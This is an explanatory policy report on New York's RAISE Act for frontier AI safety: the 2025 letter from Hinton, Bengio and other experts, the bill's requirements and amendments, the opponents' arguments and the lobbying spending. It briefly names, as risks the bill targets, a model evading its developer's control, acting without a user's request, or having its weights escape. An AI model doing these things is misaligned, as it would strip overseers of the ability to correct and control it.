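# The 2025 letter by Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and other AI experts in support of New York's RAISE Act

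## What is the RAISE Act, and what did the legislature pass in June 2025?

In 2025 nearly 40 AI experts published a letter supporting the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, a New York bill on the safety of the most powerful AI models. They included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two founders of modern AI. Congress had passed no similar law, and technology groups were lobbying hard against the bill. Governor Kathy Hochul could sign it, veto it or send it back for changes.

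Hinton, a professor emeritus at the University of Toronto, shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for work on artificial neural networks, the technique behind today's AI systems. He left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the dangers of AI. Bengio, a professor at the Université de Montréal, shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science, with Hinton and Yann LeCun. He chairs the International AI Safety Report, a scientific review of the risks of advanced AI.

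### The sponsors and their reasons

Alex Bores, a Democrat in the State Assembly, the lower house of New York's legislature, wrote the bill. Andrew Gounardes, also a Democrat, sponsored it in the State Senate. Bores has a master's degree in computer science and worked for several years at the data-analysis company Palantir and then at startups, according to Pluribus News' *N.Y. lawmakers make final push for AI regulations*.

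In an interview for Transformer's *An intense battle over the RAISE Act is entering its final stretch*, Bores traced the bill to promises leading AI companies made to the White House in 2023. The companies had volunteered to test their models before release and to report publicly on them. He said they then failed to live up to the spirit of those promises by skipping the right safety checks and releasing models without public documents describing the models' risks and test results.

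Bores blamed competition for this more than bad intentions. In *The RAISE Act can stop the AI industry's race to the bottom*, he gave the example of a company that spends six months on safety testing while a rival spends three. The rival launches first and takes market share, so the first company cuts its own testing to three months in the next round, then to two, then to one. He proposed a legal minimum that would bind all competitors. As a precedent, he cited New York's data-security law, which requires companies to maintain reasonable protections and report breaches, and lets the attorney general sue those that do not. The comparison is limited because data breaches are common and regulators have long experience judging them, while no AI model had yet caused harm on the scale that the RAISE Act addressed.

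Gounardes (2025), in *Sen. Gounardes' AI Safety Bill Passes the State Senate*, compared the bill to a rule requiring seatbelts and airbags. His press release noted that many AI companies had already agreed to write safety plans, but no law required them to. It also cited OpenAI's finding that its latest model could help experts plan the reproduction of a known biological threat and was "on the cusp" of helping novices. MultiState's *The RAISE Act* (2025) quoted the memo Bores filed with the bill, which said the aim was to "reduce the chance that AI, intentionally or unintentionally, kills us all."

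### What the bill as passed required

Both houses passed the same text, numbered S6953-B in the Senate and A6453-B in the Assembly. The B marks the second amended version. The official print, New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), is five pages long.

The bill imposed duties on "large developers" of frontier models. An AI model counted as a frontier model only if its training took more than 10^26 computational operations (single additions, multiplications and the like) and the computing for that training cost more than $100 million. The bill counted only the final training run and priced it at average published rates for cloud computing in the United States. A company with its own data centers therefore could not avoid the threshold by showing that its own computing cost less.

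The definition of a frontier model also covered some models made by knowledge distillation, in which developers train a smaller model to match the abilities of a larger one, often using the larger model's output. A model distilled from a frontier model counted as a frontier model itself if its own computing cost more than $5 million. AI companies often make the cheaper versions of their flagship products this way; MultiState, a firm that follows state legislation, gave OpenAI's o3-mini as an example. The rule had less effect on outsiders who distill someone else's model, because a large developer also had to have spent more than $100 million in total on training frontier models. A newcomer with one $6 million distilled model would have had no obligations under the bill.

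In *New York Governor Must Decide Fate of AI Safety Bill* (2025), MultiState expected the bill to apply to only a handful of companies, such as OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, xAI and Meta. Transformer noted that because the test was spending, not revenue, the bill could also cover a company like Safe Superintelligence, which is thought to train large models but not yet earn anything from them. The bill exempted universities' academic research. It covered models developed, deployed or operating even partly in New York, which MultiState thought would make it a national standard in practice.

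The rest of the bill depended on its definition of "critical harm". The term covered the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in damage, that a large developer caused or materially enabled by using, storing or releasing a frontier model. The harm also had to result either from someone creating or using a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or from a model acting with "no meaningful human intervention" in a way that, if a person did it, would be a crime requiring intent, recklessness or gross negligence. This definition was narrower than much of the discussion of the bill suggested. Bores and others spoke of crippling cyberattacks, but an attack that a human hacker directed with a model's help would not qualify, however much damage it did.

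If another person inflicted the harm, the developer's activities counted as a cause only if they were a substantial factor, that person's conduct was a foreseeable consequence of them, and better design, security or safety procedures could reasonably have prevented or lessened the harm. In the Assembly debate, a member asked Bores about a hypothetical AI system that brought down a plane with 87 passengers, too few to meet the threshold. Bores replied that existing law would deal with liability after such an event, and that the threshold defined the extreme cases developers had to plan for.

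Before deploying a frontier model, a large developer had to write and implement a safety plan, which the bill called a safety and security protocol. The plan had to cover:

- protections that, if they worked, would appropriately reduce the risk of critical harm;
- cybersecurity against theft or misuse of the model, including by sophisticated attackers;
- in detail, the tests for unreasonable risk, including whether people could misuse or modify the model and whether it could evade its developer's control;
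- the senior staff responsible for compliance.

The bill required the developer to publish the plan but allowed it to redact trade secrets and some other sensitive material. The attorney general and the state's Division of Homeland Security and Emergency Services would each receive the public version and could request a fuller one, redacted only where federal law required it. The developer also had to review the plan every year and keep records of its tests, detailed enough for outsiders to repeat them, until five years after the model went out of use. Bores listed "follow that plan" among the bill's requirements. That duty comes from a single word in the text, "implement", with some support from a ban on knowingly false or materially misleading statements in the documents.

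A separate clause barred a large developer from deploying a frontier model "if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm." This was broader than a ban on releasing models that fail the company's own tests, which is how Bores and Transformer both described it. The clause did not mention those tests, so the attorney general could in principle have challenged a release that the developer had tested and cleared. "Deploy" also included a company's own use of its model, except for training, evaluation and compliance with the law, so a developer could not fully avoid the clause by keeping a dangerous model in-house. The clause's likely force is hard to judge because the bill never defined an unreasonable risk. Ranjit Singh of the think tank Data & Society told Transformer that much would depend on how the attorney general interpreted "reasonable".

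Developers also had to report a safety incident to the attorney general and the homeland security division within 72 hours of learning of it, or of learning enough to reasonably believe that one had happened. A safety incident was either a critical harm or one of four lesser kinds of event that gave "demonstrable evidence" of an increased risk of critical harm: a model acting on its own without a user's request, the theft or escape of its weights (the numbers, adjusted in training, that determine what a model does), a critical failure of safety controls, and unauthorized use.

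The attorney general could seek up to $10 million for a first violation of any of these rules and up to $30 million for each later one, along with a court order to stop. The bill did not give private citizens a right to sue. It also did not require a "kill switch" for shutting a model down, as ASIS International noted when comparing it with SB 1047, the stricter California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed in 2024.

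### What the first draft contained

Press accounts often confuse different versions of the bill. On the night of the vote, Bloomberg Law's *New York Legislature Approves Sweeping AI Safety Measure* (2025) still gave the bill's number as 6453A, the version before last. The versions differ greatly. Bores's original text of 5 March, New York State Assembly's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), was longer and stricter.

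| Provision | As introduced, March 2025 | As passed, June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Independent audit | Every year, with a published report | None |
| Staff who report risks | Protection from retaliation, with penalties of up to $10,000 per employee | None |
| Affiliated companies | Joint liability if they had arranged their structure to avoid paying | None |
| Safety plan before training | For companies about to become large developers | None |
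| Distilled models | All those distilled from a frontier model | Only those costing over $5 million |
| Crimes by a model | "Limited human intervention" | "No meaningful human intervention" |
| Maximum penalty | 5% of total training compute cost, then 15% | $10 million, then $30 million |

Bores's memo had said that AI labs needed to do four things: have a safety plan, have a third party review it, not fire employees who flag risks, and disclose major security incidents. By June, the bill no longer included the third-party audit or the employee protection. MultiState reported that the audit had raised concerns about its cost and effectiveness. Days after the vote, a California expert group on frontier models recommended third-party audits in its final report. The audit was probably the biggest loss, because without it the state would learn how well a plan was working mainly from the company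 that wrote it.

The employee section that was cut would have protected anyone with reasonable cause to believe that a developer's activities posed an unreasonable or substantial risk of critical harm, even if the employer was obeying the law. It extended to contractors and unpaid advisers who worked on such risks. Whistleblower Network News had welcomed the section in *New York's Proposed RAISE Act Includes Employee Protections for AI Whistleblowers* (2025) but argued that a federal law was still necessary. Bores defended the cut, saying that New York's Labor Law already covered "most (if not all)" of the same conduct.

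The lost clause on affiliated companies covered cases where a company places a risky business in a subsidiary with few assets, leaving little to collect if the state wins a penalty. It required courts to disregard such an arrangement when the companies had purposely and unreasonably set it up to limit their liability and it would hinder recovery. Without the clause, the attorney general would have had to rely on general law.

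Replacing the old percentages with fixed caps raised the maximum penalties for developers that had spent less than $200 million training their frontier models and lowered them for developers that had spent more. For a developer that had spent $1 billion, the maximum for a first violation fell from $50 million to $10 million.

### The votes, and the way to the governor

Gounardes introduced the Senate version on 27 March. The Assembly bill was amended on 16 May and 9 June, according to Open States' *A 6453* (2025), and the Senate bill on 3 and 9 June. On 12 June the Senate passed S6953-B by 58 votes to 1, according to PRIA's *Relates to the training and use of artificial intelligence frontier models*. The Assembly substituted the Senate bill for its own and passed it the same day. Bores wrote afterwards that nearly every Democrat and a majority of Republicans in the legislature had supported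 it.

New York governors can take months to decide on a bill, while governors in many states have only days or weeks. The state constitution gives the governor 10 days, not counting Sundays, or 30 if the legislature is out of session, but that period starts only when the bill reaches the governor, and the constitution sets no deadline for delivering it. According to MultiState, lawmakers hold most bills until the governor asks for them, under a long-standing agreement. Governors tend to leave controversial bills until the end of the year. In June 2023, for example, the legislature passed a ban on non-compete agreements, which stop employees from moving to a rival firm. Hochul called for the bill on 22 December and vetoed it.

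The wait gives the governor time to negotiate changes to the bill. In a process called a chapter amendment, the governor agrees on changes with the sponsor and legislative leaders, signs the bill as passed, and relies on them to pass a second bill with the changes in the next session. The changes may be technical, or they may remove most of the original bill's substance. The legislature isn't legally required to pass the second bill, though MultiState knew of no case in which it had refused. Hochul has used chapter amendments more than any previous governor, on about one bill in seven.

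The RAISE Act reached Hochul on 9 December, almost six months after the vote. She signed it on 19 December on condition that lawmakers replace most of its text. A New York State Senate bill to amend the act repeals the whole article that the legislature approved in June and replaces it with a new one of the same name.

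## Who signed the experts' letter, and what did it argue?

The experts' letter became public in July 2025, about a month after both houses had passed the bill, when Hochul had yet to decide on it. The Brooklyn Eagle, a local newspaper, reported the letter under the headline "Top AI experts back Gounardes' RAISE Act".

The letter's full text and list of signatories are hard to find, and most of what is known about its contents comes from that newspaper report. It is unclear who organised the letter, whether the experts addressed it only to Hochul, and whether more than one version circulated. The experts reportedly warned that AI could help people carry out cyberattacks and make biological weapons. They described the bill's requirements as light and said it relied on transparency instead of strict control.

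### The signatories

Hinton and Bengio are the only signatories who can be named with confidence. The others' fields, employers and any ties to AI companies or advocacy groups are unknown.

Neither Hinton nor Bengio worked for a company that the bill was likely to cover. Hinton had left Google two years earlier, though he had other connections to the industry, including his former doctoral student Ilya Sutskever, who runs Safe Superintelligence. Hinton also helped develop knowledge distillation, the technique behind the bill's special rule for smaller models.

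Bengio co-founded Element AI, a Montreal company that built AI software for businesses. The software company ServiceNow agreed to buy it in 2020. By the time of the letter, his closest ties were to people who wanted stricter AI rules. In June 2025 he had launched LawZero, a nonprofit that tries to design safer AI systems, and its first funders included the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for AI regulation.

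Hinton and Bengio have backed several bills with quite different designs. In an open letter, they and colleagues called California's SB 813 the "most responsive, well-designed model yet". As first written, SB 813 would have let private expert bodies certify AI developers and given certified developers some protection in lawsuits. The RAISE Act included neither measure. The SB 813 signatories acknowledged that they might disagree about what AI policy should be. A signature on one of these letters is therefore better evidence that a researcher wanted some regulation than that they preferred that bill's method.

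### Cyberattacks and biological weapons

The evidence on biological weapons was stronger in mid-2025 than the evidence on cyberattacks, though both had gaps. The OpenAI finding that Gounardes cited when the Senate passed the bill came from the safety document for the o3 and o4-mini models. The finding concerned only planning, and an attacker would still need materials and laboratory skill.

In July, the month the letter became public, OpenAI began treating a new product, ChatGPT agent, as if it too could give novices meaningful help in causing severe biological harm. The company called this a precaution and said it had no definitive evidence that the product could do so. In a press release of 31 July, *Sen. Gounardes & AM Bores*, Gounardes and Bores (2025) quoted a public warning by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that AI's ability to create biological threats was becoming "quite significant".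 The warning helped the sponsors because Altman headed a company that the bill would regulate.

For cyberattacks, most of the public examples involved much smaller harms than an AI-aided attack on a bank or a power grid. Gounardes's June release mentioned surveillance of citizens in China, scams run from Cambodia and a "global cybercrime network", all of which had used American AI models. Microsoft had exposed the network in February. Its members broke into paid AI accounts and resold access to customers, who made material such as fake intimate images of celebrities.

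Bores later gave an example closer to the letter's warning in his op-ed for Transformer. Hexstrike-AI was built to help companies test their own defenses, but within hours of its release, people on the dark web were discussing how to use it against flaws that software makers had not yet fixed. Bores presented this as a danger already under way, although online discussion of an attack is weaker evidence than a successful one.

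The bill's definition of critical harm fitted the warning about biological weapons much better than the warning about cyberattacks. It left out attacks that a human hacker directed, so the bill as passed did little about the kind of hacking that was most plausible in 2025.

The International AI Safety Report, which Bengio chairs, is the broadest review of the evidence. Gounardes's release cited the first edition, from January 2025, to warn that near-future AI might lead to hacking, biological attacks and a loss of human control over AI. That edition was more cautious than his summary. It said that experts interpret the evidence differently, and that some expect such risks to be decades away while others expect society-wide harm within a few years.

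The second edition, published in February 2026, gave the letter's warnings more support. It found that criminals and government-linked hackers were actively using general-purpose AI, though it was uncertain whether attackers or defenders would gain more. It also noted that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because they could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. It was still unclear how far practical obstacles, such as getting materials, would stop an attacker. Because of Bengio's role, the report is not fully independent of the letter, but about 100 experts contributed to it and governments from around the world nominated its advisory panel.

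### Were the duties light?

The description is fair if it refers to cost. A company that can spend more than $100 million on training can easily afford to write and publish a safety plan, review it yearly and report serious incidents. Transformer described the RAISE Act as primarily a transparency bill.

The bill's sponsors, Gounardes and Bores (2025), also pointed out in a 21 August release, *Sen. Gounardes and Asm. Bores*, that Amazon, Microsoft, OpenAI and dozens of other developers had agreed to follow the European Union's new code of practice for AI. They argued that this disproved the claim that the leading companies could not meet rules like New York's. The agreement did suggest that the work was feasible, but the code helps companies show that they comply with a binding EU law, so they had a reason to sign whether or not they found it easy. Meta, which the New York bill would probably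 have covered, refused to sign.

The description is harder to defend when applied to the bill's deployment ban. Willkie's *New York State Senate passes RAISE Act to establish reporting requirements* (2025), a law firm's summary, listed the ban as a separate duty alongside the safety plan. A company could publish everything the bill required and still break the law by releasing a model that was too dangerous.

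The ban was still milder than a licensing system, in which a company needs government approval before it releases a product. Under the RAISE Act, the company decided for itself whether to release, and the attorney general had to go to court to challenge that decision. The letter's description therefore fits most of the bill but leaves out its strictest clause.

Accounts of the letter also mention annual audits, which were in the March draft but not in the bill as passed. Opponents were still objecting to them in May. R Street Institute's *Coalition Urges New York Lawmakers to Avoid Heavy-Handed AI Mandates*, a letter from groups opposed to the bill, cited the subsection on audits.

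Others made the same mistake, including ASIS International, an association of security professionals, which told its readers that a qualified third party would have to review the safety plans. The most likely explanation is that summaries of the earlier draft were still circulating. If the experts' letter itself contained the error, some signatories may have thought they were supporting a stronger bill than the one going to Hochul.

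### The 2024 letter for SB 1047

Hinton and Bengio had written a similar letter a year earlier, and its full text is public. On 7 August 2024, they joined Lawrence Lessig, a Harvard law professor, and Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, in supporting California's SB 1047. *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2024) went to Governor Newsom and the leaders of both houses of the legislature. The legislature had not yet held its final votes, so they could still hope to influence lawmakers as well as the governor.

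The experts called SB 1047 the "bare minimum for effective regulation of this technology" and stressed that it had no licensing regime. In the letter, which appeared first in TIME, they wrote that potentially catastrophic AI systems faced fewer regulations than "sandwich shops or hairdressers". This comparison proves little, since the number of rules does not show whether existing law already covers a danger. Their main claim, as TIME reported, was that the risks were "probable and significant enough to make safety testing and common-sense precautions necessary".

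California's SB 1047 and New York's RAISE Act both applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train and used more than a set amount of computing power. Both also banned releases that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. In June 2024, Lennart Heim, a researcher at the RAND Corporation, told TIME that no existing system would fall under the California bill. A year later, MultiState expected New York's bill to cover about five well-known companies.

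But SB 1047 also required developers to be able to shut their models down, to hire independent auditors every year and to respect protections for employees who reported dangers. The RAISE Act as passed had none of these requirements. So in 2025 Hinton and Bengio supported a bill that fell below what they had called the bare minimum in 2024. They may have lowered their expectations after SB 1047 failed, or decided that a weaker law was better than none. Bores took a similar view, telling Transformer that "the optimal version is one that exists" when asked about acting before Congress did.

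The California legislature passed SB 1047 at the end of August 2024, and Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. He objected that the bill singled out models by size and cost, when smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that it ignored whether a model was used in a high-risk setting. The same criticism could apply to the RAISE Act, which also selected models by computing power and cost. Newsom then asked a group of experts to study the question, and their final report, in June 2025, recommended third-party audits.

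The dispute over SB 1047 also showed that leading AI researchers disagreed about regulation. The bill's opponents included LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, and Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford professor whose work on image recognition helped start the current wave of AI. LeCun worked for a company that the bill would have regulated, but Li's opposition is harder to attribute to an employer's interests. The 2025 letter shows that some of the field's most respected researchers wanted a law like the RAISE Act, but not that the field as a whole did.

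Hinton and Bengio are well placed to say how fast AI models are improving and how poorly anyone understands them. But AI researchers need biologists' help to judge whether a would-be attacker could turn a model's advice into a working weapon.

### Other supporters and the 84% poll

In the months after the letter, the bill's backers relied more on the experts' reputations than on their detailed arguments. Both sponsors' summer releases mentioned the "godfathers of AI", a press nickname for Hinton, Bengio and LeCun. In October, Transformer named Hinton as one of the bill's prominent supporters, along with labor groups, startups and investors. The startups and investors supported the bill even though opponents said it would hurt such businesses.

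Labor argued for the bill on grounds of public safety more than jobs. In a November op-ed with Wayne Spence, the president of a large union of state employees, Bores (2025) compared the bill to building codes and to inspections for asbestos and lead. They wrote that such rules make sure that what people build is safe without stopping construction. The comparison supports having a minimum standard but helps less in deciding what it should be, because inspectors know what asbestos looks like and how much of it is dangerous, while tests for catastrophic risk from AI are still new and disputed.

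Advocacy groups that had campaigned against social media companies also supported the bill. Accountable Tech (2025), which backed it alongside youth activists from across the country, said the bill would make New York one of the first states to require basic transparency about AI. The Tech Oversight Project (2025), which campaigns against the power of large technology companies, signed a coalition letter supporting the bill on 17 November. The coalition argued that lawmakers had failed to set basic protections when social media first appeared, and that young people had lived with the results for more than a decade. It also helped to organise a parents' letter in December. These groups gave the campaign a wider base than the experts could, though their argument drew on harms to children that the bill did not address.

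Supporters also cited a poll of New Yorkers, but they described the result differently. Transformer wrote that 84% backed the legislation, while The Petition Site's *Ask Governor Hochul to sign the RAISE Act*, an online petition, claimed only that 84% supported the bill's goals. The difference matters because few people would oppose preventing AI disasters, but some might object to a particular law once they heard about its costs. Transformer did not name the pollster or give the question, and both remain unclear. Without the wording, the figure is weak evidence of support for the bill itself, which most respondents had probably never heard of.

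## Who opposed the bill, with what arguments and what money?

The bill's main opponents were technology trade associations, free-market think tanks and venture capitalists. Of the 79 letters that legislators received, 73 supported the bill, according to San Francisco Public Press. But opponents also paid for lobbyists, online advertising and text messages, and a super PAC later spent millions against Bores's campaign for Congress.

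### The opponents' letters

On 12 May 2025, a month before the vote, a coalition of eight organizations and one think-tank researcher wrote to the leaders of both parties in both houses. The organizations included the trade groups Chamber of Progress and NetChoice. Their letter, R Street Institute's *Opposing Assembly Bill A. 6453 / S. 6953 (RAISE Act)* (2025), responded to the March draft. Two provisions they opposed, the annual independent audit and penalties based on a company's spending on computing, were gone by June. They also misread parts of the draft. They warned that developers might need "affirmative approval" before releasing a model, which the draft did not require, and that fines would depend on a company's headcount. The draft's only per-employee penalty was for retaliating against staff who reported risks.

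About 30 investors, ten of them from the New York firm Union Square Ventures, followed on 29 May with a milder letter, which Empire Report published as *New York Investors Raise Concerns with AI Legislation* (2025). They praised the bill's aim, asked legislators to reconsider its audit and liability rules, and offered to help redraft it. They argued that there were so few qualified AI auditors that requiring audits would delay new products and give an unproven industry power over them. The Senate's text still included the audit that day but no longer did two weeks later, so the investors got much of what they had asked for before the vote.

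The AI Alliance (2025), a group of companies and universities that promotes open-source AI, objected to the bill on 10 June, the day after the final amendments. On 17 June, five days after the bill passed, NetChoice asked Hochul to veto it. *Veto request for New York Senate Bill S6953B*, by NetChoice's policy director (Hedger, 2025), gave the fullest list of objections to the final text. The Chamber of Progress also wrote to Hochul. Tech:NYC (2025), which represents the city's technology companies, said on 18 June that the RAISE Act and other new bills would "squander" New York's position in AI.

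The American Innovators Network, a coalition of startups and venture capital firms including Andreessen Horowitz, circulated a memo in June against the RAISE Act and two other AI bills. The network warned that teachers and domestic violence support workers could face legal trouble for using AI, according to City & State's *‘Little tech’ lobby starts campaign against AI regulation bills*. The RAISE Act put no duties on people who merely used AI, so that warning could only have applied to the other bills.

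Bores told Transformer that he had shown the leading AI companies a draft in 2024 and a second draft that December, before he introduced the bill. Some replied in detail, but he said that others, especially Californian venture capital groups, offered no edits and then spent heavily to defeat it.

### A patchwork of state laws

Hedger called AI a matter of interstate commerce and predicted that separate state laws would create "an untenable compliance nightmare". The May coalition added that New York would in effect regulate developers across the country.

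This objection fits the bill as passed, which covered any frontier model operating even partly in New York. It was only a prediction in June 2025, when no other state had a comparable law. It became more concrete on 29 September, when California enacted SB 53. Most of California's rules applied to companies with over $500 million in annual revenue, while New York's depended on how much a company spent on computing.

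Bores and Gounardes agreed that a federal law would be better, but saw little chance of one. Gounardes told Transformer that Congress "can't seem to legislate its way out of a paper bag". The companies the bill would have covered were among the richest in the world and could afford to follow two similar laws. The cost of a patchwork of state laws falls hardest on small companies, which the bill did not cover.

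### Liability for other people's misuse

The May coalition compared the bill to holding a carmaker responsible for every accident on the road. Hedger similarly compared it to blaming a software company for a fraudulent letter that a criminal wrote on its word processor.

The coalition had better grounds for this complaint than Hedger did. In the March draft, a developer could be responsible for another person's act if its activities had made the harm "substantially easier or more likely". Many useful products would meet that test. The bill as passed had a stricter test that required the misuse to be foreseeable, so it already excluded the "unforeseen, creative misuses" that Hedger objected to.

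The bill's penalties were also meant to punish developers for breaching their own duties, not to compensate victims, and a developer could argue in court that someone else was responsible. Carmakers do have to answer for unsafe designs, though not for every crash.

Hedger's complaint about vagueness is harder to dismiss. The bill used words like "reasonable" and "appropriately" without saying how much testing would be enough. Courts apply such words to familiar products by looking at what competent companies normally do, but frontier AI companies were still working out those norms.

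### Open-weight models

The AI Alliance predicted that the bill would act as a "de facto ban" in New York on large models whose weights are published for anyone to download, run and modify. A developer that publishes a model's weights can't watch for misuse or cut off a user, as it could if it kept the model on its own servers, and users can train the safeguards away.

Individual programmers and small teams would have fallen far below the bill's spending threshold, so the investors were wrong to claim that they would also face prohibitive risks. The AI Alliance made the better argument that small companies would suffer indirectly if a large developer stopped offering its free models in New York, because they would then have to pay for a commercial model or use an older one.

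The bill did burden open releases more than closed ones. A safety plan had to address whether people could modify a model in ways that increased the risk of critical harm, and the ban on deployments posing an unreasonable risk also covered published weights. For most models this would have meant more testing. The bill would have barred open release only for models too dangerous to distribute that way, a restriction that is easier to defend because nobody can recall weights after release. Still, an attorney general who read "unreasonable risk" strictly could have proved the AI Alliance's prediction right.

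### Computation as a measure of danger

The AI Alliance called the bill's computing threshold an arbitrary number and a bad proxy for risk. Developers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less computing, so increasingly capable models fall below a fixed threshold. The Alliance said the bill had "become obsolete before it is even voted on".

The criticism of the threshold is sound, but the threshold decided only which developers had to test their models, and the tests were supposed to find the danger. New abilities also tend to appear first in the largest models, and the bill's rule on distilled models covered some of the cheaper ones.

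But if small models can be just as dangerous, the remedy is to regulate more developers, which the AI Alliance did not want. Its argument is a better reason to update the threshold regularly than to have no law. The amended law still uses the same threshold, according to *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster.

### Burdens on startups

Opponents spoke more about startups than about the large companies the bill named as its subject. The American Innovators Network, a coalition, said on its campaign page, *Protect New York’s Tech Economy*, that the $100 million threshold covered a company's entire life and all its research, and concluded, "So every startup will eventually be covered."

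The claim about research is false, since only the final training runs of frontier models counted toward the total. A startup could spend $500 million training fifty $10 million models from scratch and still have no obligations under the bill. A company could reach the total in small steps only by repeatedly distilling frontier models, spending more than $5 million each time.

By the opponents' own figures, the threshold was far above what a typical startup could spend. The investors wrote that New York City had over 2,000 AI startups and that its AI companies had raised more than $27 billion since 2019. That is an average of roughly $13.5 million per startup to cover all its costs. Some had raised much more. The May coalition counted 35 startups worth at least $1 billion, which had raised over $17 billion between them. A few of those could have paid for a $100 million training run, but by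 then they would hardly have been small businesses. The objection doesn't fit the bill as passed, except for the indirect effect on free models.

### Compelled speech

Hedger argued that the bill violated the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to compel speech as well as to silence it. He relied on *NetChoice v. Bonta*, a 2024 case that his organization had brought against a California law requiring online businesses to report on whether their services might expose children to harmful material. The federal appeals court for the western states held that making a business give its opinion on such harms compels speech. Hedger said that requiring an AI company to describe how it would reduce the risk of critical harm had the same flaw.

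The precedent does not bind federal courts in New York. The California reports also concerned the effects of content, which is often protected speech, whereas a safety plan mostly describes a company's own tests and security. Courts give governments more room to require such factual statements from businesses. But a developer would also have had to judge which risks were unreasonable, which is closer to an opinion.

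This was a serious legal question, but only about the duty to publish a plan. The ban on dangerous releases regulated conduct, and a severability clause kept the rest of the act in force if a court struck down one part.

### No demonstrated need

The Chamber of Progress told Hochul that the bill lacked "any demonstrated urgency to act at this scale today", according to Transformer. The May coalition had asked for evidence that the benefits would exceed the costs. The American Innovators Network said that consumer protection and criminal laws already applied to AI and that many developers already had safety procedures.

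Opponents were right that the danger was still hypothetical, and nobody had measured how much a safety plan would reduce it. Supporters relied on the experts' warnings and on the companies' own test results. Waiting for proof is a poor rule for disasters that kill hundreds of people, but a precaution still has to be worth its cost. Opponents weakened their own objection to the cost, because if the leading developers already wrote safety plans, as they argued, requiring the plans would cost little. The objection was stronger against the March draft, which included yearly audits.

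The coalition also asked why the bill exempted Empire AI, New York's university computing project, if these models were so dangerous. The draft exempted academic research at universities, without naming the project. The objection was fair, since a dangerous model is no safer at a university. But the exemption made little practical difference, because it would have mattered only if a university spent over $100 million on computing for one model.

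### Lobbying and advertising

The American Innovators Network ran the best-documented campaign against the bill. Transformer reported in October 2025 that state records showed the network had lobbying contracts worth more than $250,000 that year. The contracts covered lobbying across the state, not only on the RAISE Act. In one, the firm J Strategies offered "hyperlocal activation services", which included online petitions and recruiting people to speak up for "responsible AI".

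| Network's advertising, 2025 | Period | Spending | Times shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, on the RAISE Act | Late June to early October | Almost $60,000 | Over 6 million |
| Facebook, on the RAISE Act and other New York bills | June to early August | $57,000 to almost $70,000 | About 2 million |

These figures count how often the ads appeared, so they overstate how many people saw them. Some of the Facebook ads gave viewers a form letter to send to the governor. The campaign also texted New Yorkers in the weeks before Hochul's deadline. Gounardes mocked the ads and texts, telling San Francisco Public Press that they made it sound as if the bill would "destroy rainbows, and cookies and chocolate".

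Meta and Google's parent company, Alphabet, also lobbied in New York, focusing on bills like the RAISE Act, according to Bloomberg Government's *Big Tech Spends Big on NY AI Regulation Lobbying* (2025).

The AI Alliance began its own advertising on Meta's platforms on 23 November. Field (2025) reported in *New York’s landmark AI safety bill was defanged*, for The Verge, that the group spent an estimated $17,000 to $25,000 in a month on ads that may have reached more than two million people. The ads warned that the act would "stifle job growth" and slow an industry with 400,000 high-tech jobs in the state.

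The AI Alliance's members include Meta, IBM and Intel, as well as New York University, Cornell, Dartmouth, Carnegie Mellon, Northeastern, Notre Dame and the engineering schools of Yale and Penn. Field asked the universities whether they knew about the campaign. Only Northeastern replied, and it had not commented by publication. The universities' membership gave the ads some academic respectability, but it does not show that they approved the ads or opposed the bill. Field also described several universities' partnerships with Anthropic and OpenAI. The Anthropic ties are unlikely to have motivated opposition to the bill, since Anthropic later funded a group on Bores's side.

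### Fundraisers for the governor

Supporters of the bill also raised money for Hochul, who would decide whether to sign it. On 3 October 2025, Bores co-hosted a fundraiser for her re-election at a Manhattan restaurant, with AI experts and software engineers among the guests. It raised nearly $250,000, according to a New York Times report that San Francisco Public Press cited.

Hochul also raised money in San Francisco with help from two of the bill's opponents: Julie Samuels, the president of Tech:NYC, and Ron Conway, an investor who had signed the May letter. Donors commonly use fundraisers to seek a hearing, and no public evidence shows that either event changed Hochul's position. The dinner does suggest that the bill's supporters had money as well as arguments.

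### Leading the Future and Bores's run for Congress

Bores announced in October that he was running for a Manhattan seat in the US House of Representatives. On 17 November, before Hochul had acted on the bill, the super PAC Leading the Future made him its first target. A super PAC may spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give money to candidates. The group's leaders accused Bores of pushing "ideological and politically motivated legislation", according to Newsio's *AI industry-backed super PAC targets New York Democrat* (2025), a reposted CNBC story. Bores (2026) wrote in The Nation that three weeks later the group pledged to spend at least $10 million against him.

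Investors and technology executives launched the group in August 2025 with more than $100 million in initial funding. Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* (2026) lists $75.5 million in reported contributions to the group by 31 March 2026, including $25 million each from the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz and $12.5 million each from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and Anna Brockman. Those four people gave over 99% of that total. In April, the group said that it and its affiliates had raised more than $140 million, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). One affiliate, Build American AI, does not have to name its donors.

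Brown, Izaguirre and Riccardi (2026) reported in the Associated Press article *A New York House primary has become an AI industry family feud* that Leading the Future had spent $7.6 million against Bores through a subsidiary by mid-June. The group said it supported AI regulation but wanted Congress to lead. By then it had accepted the law as amended. Hochul had signed the act six months before the primary, so much of this spending came too late to affect the law and makes more sense as a warning to other politicians.

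Bores's allies spent more than twice as much, around $18 million according to City & State's *Micah takes Manhattan* (2026) and $19 million according to Rogelberg's *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* (2026). Most of the money came from the network around Public First, which the former congressman Brad Carson runs to counter Leading the Future. Anthropic had given $20 million to the network's nonprofit arm, and Carson said nongovernmental organizations had contributed $30 million before that. Chris Larsen, a cryptocurrency billionaire and Anthropic investor, pledged about $3.5 million more.

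Anthropic gave money to one side as a company, and the Brockmans gave to the other as individuals, so press accounts, which often called the race a fight between OpenAI and Anthropic, were only half accurate.

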